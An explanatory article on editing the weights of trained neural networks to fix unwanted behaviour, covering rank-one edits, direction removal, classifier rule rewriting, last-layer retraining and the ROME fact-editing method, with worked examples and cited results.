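# Hand-Editing Trained Neural Networks to Remove Unwanted Behaviour

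## What it means to edit a trained network by hand

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network may still do something its makers do not want, such as repeat a slur or name a prime minister who left office years ago as the current one. The makers can then change the examples and train the network again, or they can look for the particular weights that cause the fault and overwrite them. The second approach is called editing the network by hand. The phrase is a little loose, because a few lines of code usually compute the new values, and language models have designed some of these edits since November 2026.

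Editing a network by hand is somewhat like ordinary debugging. But a programmer who finds a bad line of code can usually read it, while weights have no names or comments, and a single weight may take part in many unrelated computations. Most of the difficulty is in knowing which weights to change and what else the change will damage.

### Weights, neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The standard design is the transformer, a stack of similar layers. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives the usual depth as 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

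For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent prune and edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model in which this list has 1,536 numbers. Each layer's attention and MLP read the token's vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another. A layer's addition stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, so a change to an early layer alters what every later layer reads.

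The individual positions in the residual stream's list of numbers need not mean anything. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave as before. So if a property such as toxicity shows up in the stream, an editor would look for a direction in the space rather than a special value at, say, position 412.

The MLP is where most edits happen. In simplified notation, its output for an input x is

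MLP(x) = W a(x) = a₁(x) w₁ + a₂(x) w₂ + … + aₙ(x) wₙ

Here each term belongs to one neuron. The number aᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation, or how strongly it fires on this input. The vector wᵢ is column i of the weight matrix W and doesn't depend on the input, so the neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Each neuron in the Qwen model has 4,608 weights. Two sets of 1,536 determine its activation, and the remaining 1,536 are the column it adds. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) calls these columns value vectors and notes that only a few of them get a high activation for any given token.

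The model is small by current standards, with 1.54 billion weights. About three quarters of these are in the MLPs, which have 8,960 neurons in each of 28 layers, or 250,880 in total.

The sum makes editing by hand possible because anyone who changes one column knows exactly how that layer's output will change for a given input. It is harder to predict how that change will affect the later layers.

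### Changing the data or changing the weights

Training from scratch and fine-tuning both use gradient descent, which measures the network's error on some examples, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning starts with a finished network and uses a much smaller set of examples. Popular variants such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) train only a small add-on and leave the original weights alone. A weight edit skips the training loop. Somebody computes a change Δ and replaces the weights W with W + Δ. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since in one run in *Scalpel and Brush* the agent chose 64 columns and then used gradient descent to fill in the new values.

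The usual remedy for bad behaviour is dataset curation, which means choosing, filtering, correcting or adding training examples to change what the network learns. In the 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the best-known statement of this view, the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the dataset to source code, training to a compiler, and the finished weights to the compiled binary. When a network fails on a rare case, engineers add more labelled examples of it. Karpathy dismisses the alternative in a parenthesis, writing that "coding directly in weights is kind of hard (I tried)".

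Developers still want an alternative to retraining, most obviously because of cost. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes retraining a large model to update its knowledge as prohibitively expensive. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) add in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* that even fine-tuning towards human preferences needs large sets of comparison data, which are costly to collect. Small edits, however, can be very cheap. All the experiments in *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), which tests tiny gradient-trained edits and a weight edit written by a frontier model, cost about $49 in rented computing.

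According to *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026), methods that avoid gradients let a developer respond quickly to a newly discovered attack without retraining, log each intervention, and roll it back if it goes wrong. These methods include prompting as well as weight edits.

Another reason to edit a network by hand is precision. Mitchell's 2022 Stanford lecture, *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, showed three language models that still named Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson had taken over. Retraining a whole network to correct one name seems excessive. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Yonatan Belinkov describes a similarly targeted approach to private data, which removes memorised personal information by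 translating particular neurons into the words they promote, demoting the sensitive words, and writing the result back into the weights.

The benefit of precision is less clear. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave frontier language models access to the weights of a model with 494 million parameters, plus sixteen examples of a simple task such as naming antonyms or capital cities, and asked for an edit that would make the small model do the task unprompted. Claude Fable 5.1 changed a median of 8,512 weights, 0.002% of the model, and its finished edits averaged 88.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning every weight on the same sixteen examples reached 86.5%. But the editing models also knew the tasks and wrote extra examples. When limited to the sixteen examples, Fable 5.1 scored 79.5% on the one data split tried,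 below the 85.5–87.5% of the fine-tuning methods. The edits were therefore far smaller but not clearly better. They also taught the model a skill, which may be easier than removing one.

Fine-tuning may also be better at making small corrections than its reputation suggests. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that in earlier comparisons, researchers had trained the network on each correction until it learned that correction perfectly, then moved on to the next. When Yang, Tang and colleagues instead cycled through all the corrections in small batches, as is normal in fine-tuning, and tuned better-chosen parts of the network, fine-tuning beat the specialised editing methods by large margins.

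### Three basic edits

The bluntest edit is to zero a neuron. Setting its column wᵢ to zeros deletes its term from the sum:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) aᵢ(x) wᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 for a neuron that is off and 0 for the rest. Researchers also do this temporarily, to see which behaviour suffers, and call it ablation. As a repair it suits a neuron that does only one thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several apparently unrelated things, and zeroing one of those removes all of its uses together.

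A rank-one edit adds something instead:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The product uvᵀ is a matrix whose columns are all multiples of u. Given an input a, the list of neuron activations, the edited matrix produces W′a = Wa + u(v·a). Here v·a is a single number that is large when the activations resemble the pattern v. The edit therefore adds u to the residual stream when the input looks like v, and otherwise adds little.

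One run in *Scalpel and Brush* illustrates the rule. The agent had to raise a score for how closely the notation in the Qwen model's answers to differential equations matches that of reference answers, which put braces around subscripts and exponents. It built a detector v from 85 neurons in the last layer for when the model was about to choose whether to write a brace, and used a direction that favours braces as u. The notation score on second-order equations rose from 0.461 to 0.551. As a control, Koltcov and colleagues tried edits of the same size with random columns or random directions. These moved the score by at most about 0.007, so the choice of direction mattered. The share of correct solutions went from 88% to 84%.

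The remaining edit removes a direction. Let d be a vector of length 1 that points along the unwanted property. Then

W′ = W − d dᵀW

If the original matrix would have written a vector y into the stream, the edited one writes y − d(d·y). Since d·d = 1, this is y with its component along d removed. To remove several mutually perpendicular directions, one subtracts a term like this for each, as Uppaal and colleagues do to reduce toxic language. The edit guarantees only that this matrix writes nothing along d. Other layers can still write along d, and the stream may already contain some of it from earlier on, so people tend to apply the edit across many layers.

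All three are rank-one edits. Zeroing neuron i uses u = −wᵢ and a v that selects only that neuron, and removing a direction uses u = −d and v = Wᵀd. The algebra is easy, so nearly all of the work goes into choosing u and v.

### Why guessing fails

One could try to avoid that work by trial and error. Take the 250,880 neurons of the Qwen model and suppose, optimistically, that zeroing one and testing the result takes a second. Trying every neuron takes just under three days. But if the behaviour depends on two neurons, either of which can produce it alone, no single test will reveal them, and the number of pairs is

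250,880 × 250,879 / 2 ≈ 31.5 billion

Testing every pair of neurons at one pair a second would take about a thousand years. There are about 2.6 quadrillion triples, and the notation edit above used 85 neurons. These figures cover only the choice of which neurons to turn on or off. A rank-one edit also requires finding the right values for u and v.

Removing many neurons at random also damages a model. When Koltcov and colleagues zeroed a random 5% of the neurons in every layer, the share of second-order equations that the model solved correctly fell from 88% to 48%, and with 20% it fell to zero. Yet their agent found two sets, of 31,360 and 37,632 neurons, whose removal left the share at 86% and 84% respectively, and the sets had only 86 neurons in common. Whether the model can do without a given neuron therefore depends on which others have been removed, so it is risky to conclude from a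 harmless cut that the removed neurons did nothing.

### How a correct cut still does damage

Removing exactly the right direction can still break something else. In a residual stream with only two dimensions, toxicity might lie along d = (1, 0) and a harmless concept, perhaps medical vocabulary, along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so removing d subtracts 0.6 × (1, 0) from the harmless concept and leaves (0, 0.8).

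The concept vector's squared length is now 0.64, a loss of 36%. A later layer that reads the concept along its old direction will get a signal of 0.64 instead of 1. A concept at right angles to toxicity, along (0, 1), would lose nothing. In general, the fraction of squared length lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between the concept's original direction and the toxicity direction.

A real model has limited room to keep its concepts at right angles. A space of 1,536 dimensions holds at most 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. The hypothesis that networks let concepts use overlapping directions is called superposition. Editors can avoid some of the overlap if they know about it. Uppaal and colleagues find their directions by comparing toxic with non-toxic sentences, but the difference between the two also contains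 general information about grammar and common words. Before choosing what to remove, they take out the component along the average non-toxic sentence to keep the edit from affecting that information.

### Four tests of a repair

A good repair has to stop the unwanted behaviour, including when the same request is worded differently. It also has to preserve the network's other abilities and keep the behaviour from returning, even after someone trains the network further.

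It is easy to misjudge even whether the behaviour has stopped. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined methods for correcting facts whose reported success rates were about 96%. The standard evaluation fed the edited model the correct answer piece by piece while it was answering, and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. When the model wrote freely, six methods averaged 38.5% on questions that the unedited model had got wrong. After 1,000 corrections in sequence, success dropped to about 10%.

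Narrow edits tend to fail when the prompt is reworded. As Mitchell's lecture explains, a correction about the prime minister should carry over to "Who is the UK PM?" but should not affect a question about the deputy prime minister. The edits that Skianis and Likas studied depended on the prompt format the editing model had seen. With a question-and-answer wording, the accuracy of Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with the sixteen examples in its prompt still reached 89%. When the editing model knew in advance that its edits would be scored on four wordings, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84% and the median edit grew to 8.7 million weights. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* raises the more basic concern that editing, like an adversarial attack, pushes the output to a chosen target with the least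 effort, and may do so through a shortcut that has little to do with meaning.

A small edit may still harm a network's other abilities. The edits that Gemini 4 Argon wrote for Skianis and Likas lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 13 points on average, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 numbers each. Measuring only one ability can also hide damage to another. In *Scalpel and Brush*, one run removed 22% of the neurons and kept the notation score within the permitted loss, but the share of correct second-order solutions fell from 88% to 72%.

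The least tested property of a repair is whether it lasts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated material, in 254 configurations. The edits generally decayed, and in one case with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the success rate fell from 93% to 50%. Facts from the original training seem to last better. In tests on GPT-2 XL, *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survived later fine-tuning less well than those the model had learned in the ordinary way. One explanation, from ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, is that a network encodes knowledge redundantly across many layers, so an edit suppresses the old answer without deleting it. Oddly, Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers erased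 more edits than fine-tuning all the layers, so an edit can apparently fail even when the edited weights don't change.

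## Correcting an image classifier's mistaken rule

An image classifier picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. It learns from labelled photographs and may come to depend on anything in them that predicts the label. Most photographs of cows show a pasture, so a classifier can learn to rely on grass and miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call a link like the one between grass and cows a spurious correlation.

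In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tried to correct mistakes of this kind by editing weights. One test case was VGG16, a standard network that they trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. On snowy roads, it mistook a motor scooter for a snowmobile and a traffic light for a snowplough. The other was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text labels. When someone stuck a note with the handwritten word "iPod" on a mug, CLIP classified the mug as an iPod. A blank note did not have this effect, which indicates that the writing caused the error.

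The usual remedy is to collect photographs that break the pattern and train on those. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this is laborious and that networks learn unintended rules even from carefully curated data. It is also hard to predict what the network will learn from the new photographs, such as whether training on cars with wooden wheels will help it recognise a scooter with wooden wheels.

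### A layer as a memory

The editing method came from work on image generators. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues changed what a trained generator draws, for instance by replacing the domes on its churches with trees. They treat one layer of the network as a memory that stores a value for each key. An image network keeps a separate vector for each location in the picture. The vector that enters the layer at a location is the key, and the layer's output for it is the value. Similar things in different pictures tend to have similar keys, so changing the value stored under the key for "dome" changes domes everywhere.

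The edit has to store a new value t under a key k while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. If the layer is just a matrix W, and W already fits its existing pairs as well as a matrix can (in the least-squares sense), the best solution is a rank-one edit:

W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with u = (t − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over the layer's usual keys, so it records which directions are most common among them. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the detector away from these directions. Suppose keys have only two dimensions, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k = (1, 1). The detector C⁻¹k is then (0.01, 1). Its dot product is 1.01 with k and 0.01 with the very common key (1, 0), so the common key gets about 1% of the change that k gets. If k itself were the detector, the common key would get half.

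A real layer also normalises and clips its output, so no formula gives u exactly. Bau and colleagues hold the detector fixed and find u by gradient descent.

One of their experiments compares this edit with zeroing neurons. Their church generator had learned to draw stock-photo watermarks, and 1,000 generated images contained 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 neurons that best matched the text left 6 at the bottom, and zeroing 60 left 4 but began to distort the churches. A rank-one edit, guided by ten images in which a person had marked the text, removed all the visible watermarks and changed little else in the images. So the watermark rule seems to have depended on a direction that many neurons share.

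### Making snow look like road

To adapt this to a classifier, Santurkar and colleagues needed a key and a value. They took an ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and pasted a snow texture over it, so the original and edited pictures differed only in the road surface. They then ran both through VGG16. The keys were the vectors entering the last convolutional layer at the snowy locations, and the values were that layer's outputs at the same locations for the original picture. After the edit, which does not use the label "police van", the rest of the network receives roughly the signal for "road" when a picture shows a snowy road.

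The edit was tested on real photographs from Flickr, with about 20 for each of seven classes, such as fire trucks and school buses, except traffic lights, for which only nine usable photographs were found. Accuracy improved across several classes, although the edit used only one example, a synthetic picture from a class outside the test. The edit risked making the network fail on pictures where snow matters. ImageNet's 50,000 test images include 246 that contain snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images.

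The researchers edited CLIP to map the word "iPod" to a blank patch. Each edit used one picture, either of a teapot with the handwritten note or of a can opener with typed text pasted on. Either edit corrected all the errors on six household objects. The test was tiny, and one of the six objects was a teapot, the same kind of object used for one of the edits.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

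Santurkar and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on the same single examples, adjusting either one layer or that layer and all later ones. Neither version helped on the snow photographs. On the iPod notes, tuning one layer fixed only some of the errors. Tuning the later layers as well fixed most of them, but the network then tended to mislabel other pictures as teapots and got worse at recognising real iPods.

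A larger test used automatically altered photographs. One program found a concept, such as a wheel, in each photograph, and another repainted it in one of eight styles, such as wood or graffiti. Editing and fine-tuning each got three or ten examples from one class, and each was allowed to lower overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. Both methods corrected many errors in the class that supplied the examples. In other classes, editing often cut errors by more than 20 percentage points with three examples. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed in those classes, and more examples often made it worse.

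This is probably because the two methods used different information, although they started from the same photographs. If every picture with a wooden wheel in the fine-tuning examples is labelled "car", then the rule "wooden wheels mean car" fits those examples. Editing also uses the original picture, which shows directly that the wheel should make no difference. Editing was no faster, as each run of either method took a little over a minute.

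In a later study, *Edit at your own risk* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues used the same kind of picture pairs but let gradient descent choose both halves of a low-rank edit, without computing C. They concluded that some of the original method's effectiveness comes simply from keeping the edit low-rank, which suggests that the theory of keys and values doesn't fully explain the edit's success. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that edits became much less effective without the rank-one restriction. They think the unrestricted edits overfitted the few examples.

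### What an edit does to robustness

Brown and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether edited classifiers still work on imperfect pictures. They edited several networks on the snow task and on the repainted pictures, then tested them on images with blur and other corruptions. They measured how much the edit changed accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, and how much accuracy the edited network lost when the pictures the edit was meant to fix were corrupted.

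Editing nearly always made the first measure worse, so a network can pass the usual accuracy test after an edit and still be more fragile than before. The second measure also got worse, but this is weaker evidence because almost any classifier does worse on blurred pictures, edited or not.

The damage depended on the method and the layer. The low-rank edit of one layer cost less robustness than fine-tuning the whole network. Brown and colleagues also propose a compromise, in which one fine-tunes a single layer and then moves only part of the way from the old weights W to the new weights W′:

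W_final = (1 − α)W + αW′

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value keeps more of the original network. For many layers, limiting the number of weights that change preserved more robustness than fine-tuning the whole network, but for some layers it preserved less.

### Retraining only the last layer

Better data can also correct a shortcut without retraining the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier can use it as a clue. An ordinarily trained classifier was 98.1% accurate on average but only 74.9% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

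The classifier had still learned to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a network trained on much the same data reached 93.7% accuracy on its worst group. The earlier layers were extracting useful information about the bird, but the last layer was giving too much weight to the background. So the researchers replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on about 500 images in which all four combinations of bird type and background were equally common.

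| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond men make up 1% of the images, and the ordinary classifier used gender as a clue to hair colour. The averages fell in both tasks. Part of that drop was probably unavoidable, because the average weights each group by how common it was in the training data, where the misleading clue is usually right.

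Retraining more of the network did not help. Retraining every layer from scratch on the same balanced images gave 35.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, presumably because a few hundred images are far too few for learning visual features. Yet the earlier layers hardly needed balanced data. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained them without any mismatched images, accuracy on the worst group was initially 31.9%. Training a new last layer on balanced images raised it to 89.9%.

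Retraining only the last layer has limits. ImageNet classifiers tend to judge an object by its texture, and one standard network relied on shape in only 21.4% of the pictures where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

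The Waterbirds and snow results come from different tests, so it is not clear which method corrects a shortcut better. The edit needs one doctored picture, while training the new last layer takes hundreds of pictures labelled by background as well as by bird. Both methods also require someone to know that the background is the problem, although Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later variant that avoids the extra labels by giving more weight to held-out images that the network gets wrong.

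### Training a network to be easy to edit

Language models have also edited classifiers, a practice known as weight-space programming. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, asked whether a classifier could be prepared for such editing. Their language-model editors had to move a concept to another class, fix a confusion between two classes, or correct a misclassified subgroup. Each editor received the classifier's responses to five or eight example images and to 64 images whose labels should stay the same, but never saw the images themselves. It could make at most eight edits, without using gradients.

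In a pilot study, the editors mostly changed the last layer with a rank-one edit. Ropinski and Kranz built a training method around that habit, which they call Edit-Ready Training. During training, the program repeatedly makes a temporary edit of this form:

W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

The vector d points from the average features of the reference images towards those of the concept. The vectors e_t and e_y select the rows of the new and the old class, so the edit raises the new class's score and lowers the old class's score whenever the concept appears. The program measures how well the edit works on unseen images and how much it disturbs other predictions. It adjusts all the network's weights to improve both measures, and discards the edit.

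Each later edit's score was its success rate minus its side effects. When GPT-6 Astra made the edits, the mean score rose from 0.63 on ordinary networks to 0.74 on networks prepared with Edit-Ready Training. For Claude Opus 5.5, it rose from 0.60 to 0.72. The gains came mainly where ordinary networks were hard to edit. For example, when Opus had to reassign bird species in a transformer Waterbirds classifier, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.76. In four of the nine settings, preparation made little difference on average. An older method that rehearses gradient steps scored 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus, and the difference from Edit-Ready Training was not statistically significant.

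As a side effect, accuracy on the full test set fell 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited network with every training method. Santurkar and colleagues had ruled out any edit that lowered accuracy by more than 0.25 points, though on different tasks.

### Somebody has to name the mistake

Santurkar and colleagues fixed VGG16 without having to find the neurons for snow. A person outlined the road, the network's response to that region supplied the key, and the original road supplied the value. The researchers chose the layer by trying several on the repainted pictures, where later layers generally worked better. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025), which edits the treatment of whole classes, still describes where to edit as an underexplored question in vision models.

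The person also has to judge whether the concept is irrelevant. Treating snow as road is sensible for a school bus, but could be a mistake for a class recognisable only by its snow. Santurkar and colleagues removed such cases from their large test by hand, including those where the repainted concept was a dog and the task was to name its breed.

Repainting can also help to find suspicious concepts. When Santurkar and colleagues repainted the grass in ImageNet pictures, VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies did not change. The results also varied between networks trained on the same data. Repainting trees lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30% but VGG16's by less than 5%, so inspecting the dataset alone would not have revealed which network had the problem. However, the search only covers concepts that an object detector can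 outline.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, observe that in earlier editing work "someone has already decided what is wrong". They gave Claude Opus 5.5 vision models that might contain an engineering fault, such as reversed colour channels or flipped filters, and in most rounds did not tell it whether there was one. The agent repaired the model in 123 of 162 runs with a fault and left all 21 sound models alone. It made the repair in 115 of the 124 runs where it diagnosed the fault correctly, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong. Li and colleagues then wrote a repair script, already knowing the kinds of fault. On 48 of the faulty models, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33. On five kinds of fault that the script did not cover, the agent repaired 15 out of 15 and the script 4. Most of these engineering faults can be reversed exactly,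 unlike a learned shortcut, so they are easier to undo once identified.

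## Rewriting one fact in a language model

A wrong fact is easier to diagnose than a mistaken visual rule, because anyone who knows the right answer can write down both the error and its correction. This may be why so much of the work on editing language model weights concerns facts. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME writes one fact into one weight matrix, using the key-and-value algebra that had already worked on image generators.

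ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle and the object is Seattle. The researchers worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They first asked where in the model the subject's name leads to the object.

### Causal tracing

Their answer came from a procedure called causal tracing, which runs the model on the same sentence in three ways:

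1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record the residual stream's vector for every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

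If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored vector carried information that helps produce the answer. Repeating this run for every token and layer shows where that information is.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the lost 18.6 percentage points. Restoring vectors at the end of the sentence also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there.

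The researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately to distinguish their effects. Restoring a single MLP's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, they froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, and restoring a vector from the lowest layers no longer helped.

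They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers read the subject's name and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention in later layers copies this to the end of the sentence. An exception is Mitsubishi Electric, where the word "Electric" hardly matters when the model recalls the location of the company's headquarters. They had to restore ten layers at once, which suggests that a fact builds up over several layers, while ROME edits only one. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a fact equally well.

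### Deriving the edit

Let W be the second matrix of an MLP, the one whose columns the neurons add to the residual stream. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value v = Wk is the MLP's output there. Put all the keys that the layer already handles side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the W with the smallest total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a W satisfies

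WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should keep this error as small as possible while giving the new value v\* for the new key k\*, so that Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, which adds the condition to the quantity being minimised:

L = ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk\* − v\*)

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes VKᵀ and leaves (Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = Λk\*ᵀ. As in the edit for image generators, call KKᵀ the matrix C. It is symmetric, so multiplying by its inverse gives

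Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that scales the edit to close that gap exactly. Nobody can list every key a trained model uses, so the researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

For a small example, let keys have two dimensions and values be single numbers. The layer has stored the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under (1, 1), so W = (3, 2). The new fact has the key k\* = (0, 1), which currently gives 2, and the editor wants 6. Then

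C = [2 1; 1 1], C⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2], C⁻¹k\* = (−1, 2)

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The dot product of (−1, 2) with k\* is 2, so Λ = (6 − 2)/2 = 2 and Ŵ = (3, 2) + 2 × (−1, 2) = (1, 6). The last column of the table shows a simpler edit that uses k\* itself as the detector.

| Key | Value before | After the ROME edit | After the simpler edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the new fact | 2 | 6 | 6 |
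| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ROME edit changes each of the two old values by 2, for a total squared error of 8. The simpler edit changes one old value by 4 and leaves the other alone, for a total of 16. The ROME formula therefore halves the total squared error here, but partly by changing a value that the simpler edit leaves alone.

In a real model, the editor still has to find k\* and v\*. To find k\*, ROME runs the model on the subject's name, preceded by each of 50 short random texts, and averages the activations. To find v\*, it uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model complete the sentence with the new object. A penalty discourages any v\* that changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search, and the formula then changes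 them in one step.

### The original results

Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to write into a model. False statements make a harder test, because the unedited model rates them as unlikely. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. Rephrased prompts test whether the edit carries over. Neighbouring facts are about other subjects that share the old object, and these should stay as they were. On 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL, each tested separately, the success rates were:

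| Method | Edited statement | Rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact, but found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

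Edits worked best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, which the researchers took as support for their tracing results. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. The ROME researchers presented the method as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and warned that it was not practical for large-scale use. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark.

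### Facts that should have changed too

That limitation turned out to be a large one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what else changes when an edit succeeds. Suppose an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also:

- name Prince as Carminowe's sibling
- include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings
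- name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- give the same answer when the question uses Prince's full name
- remember that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister
- leave Prince's mother unchanged

The test favoured the methods by counting only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT (a successor described below) and a third method ranged from 38% to 66% across the models. When questions used alternative names, at least 86.8% of answers were correct in every setting. But after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 26.5% of questions about logical consequences and about 38% of those that combined the new fact with another one.

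In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%. It declined to answer in 45%, with text such as "unknown", and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest. Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average.

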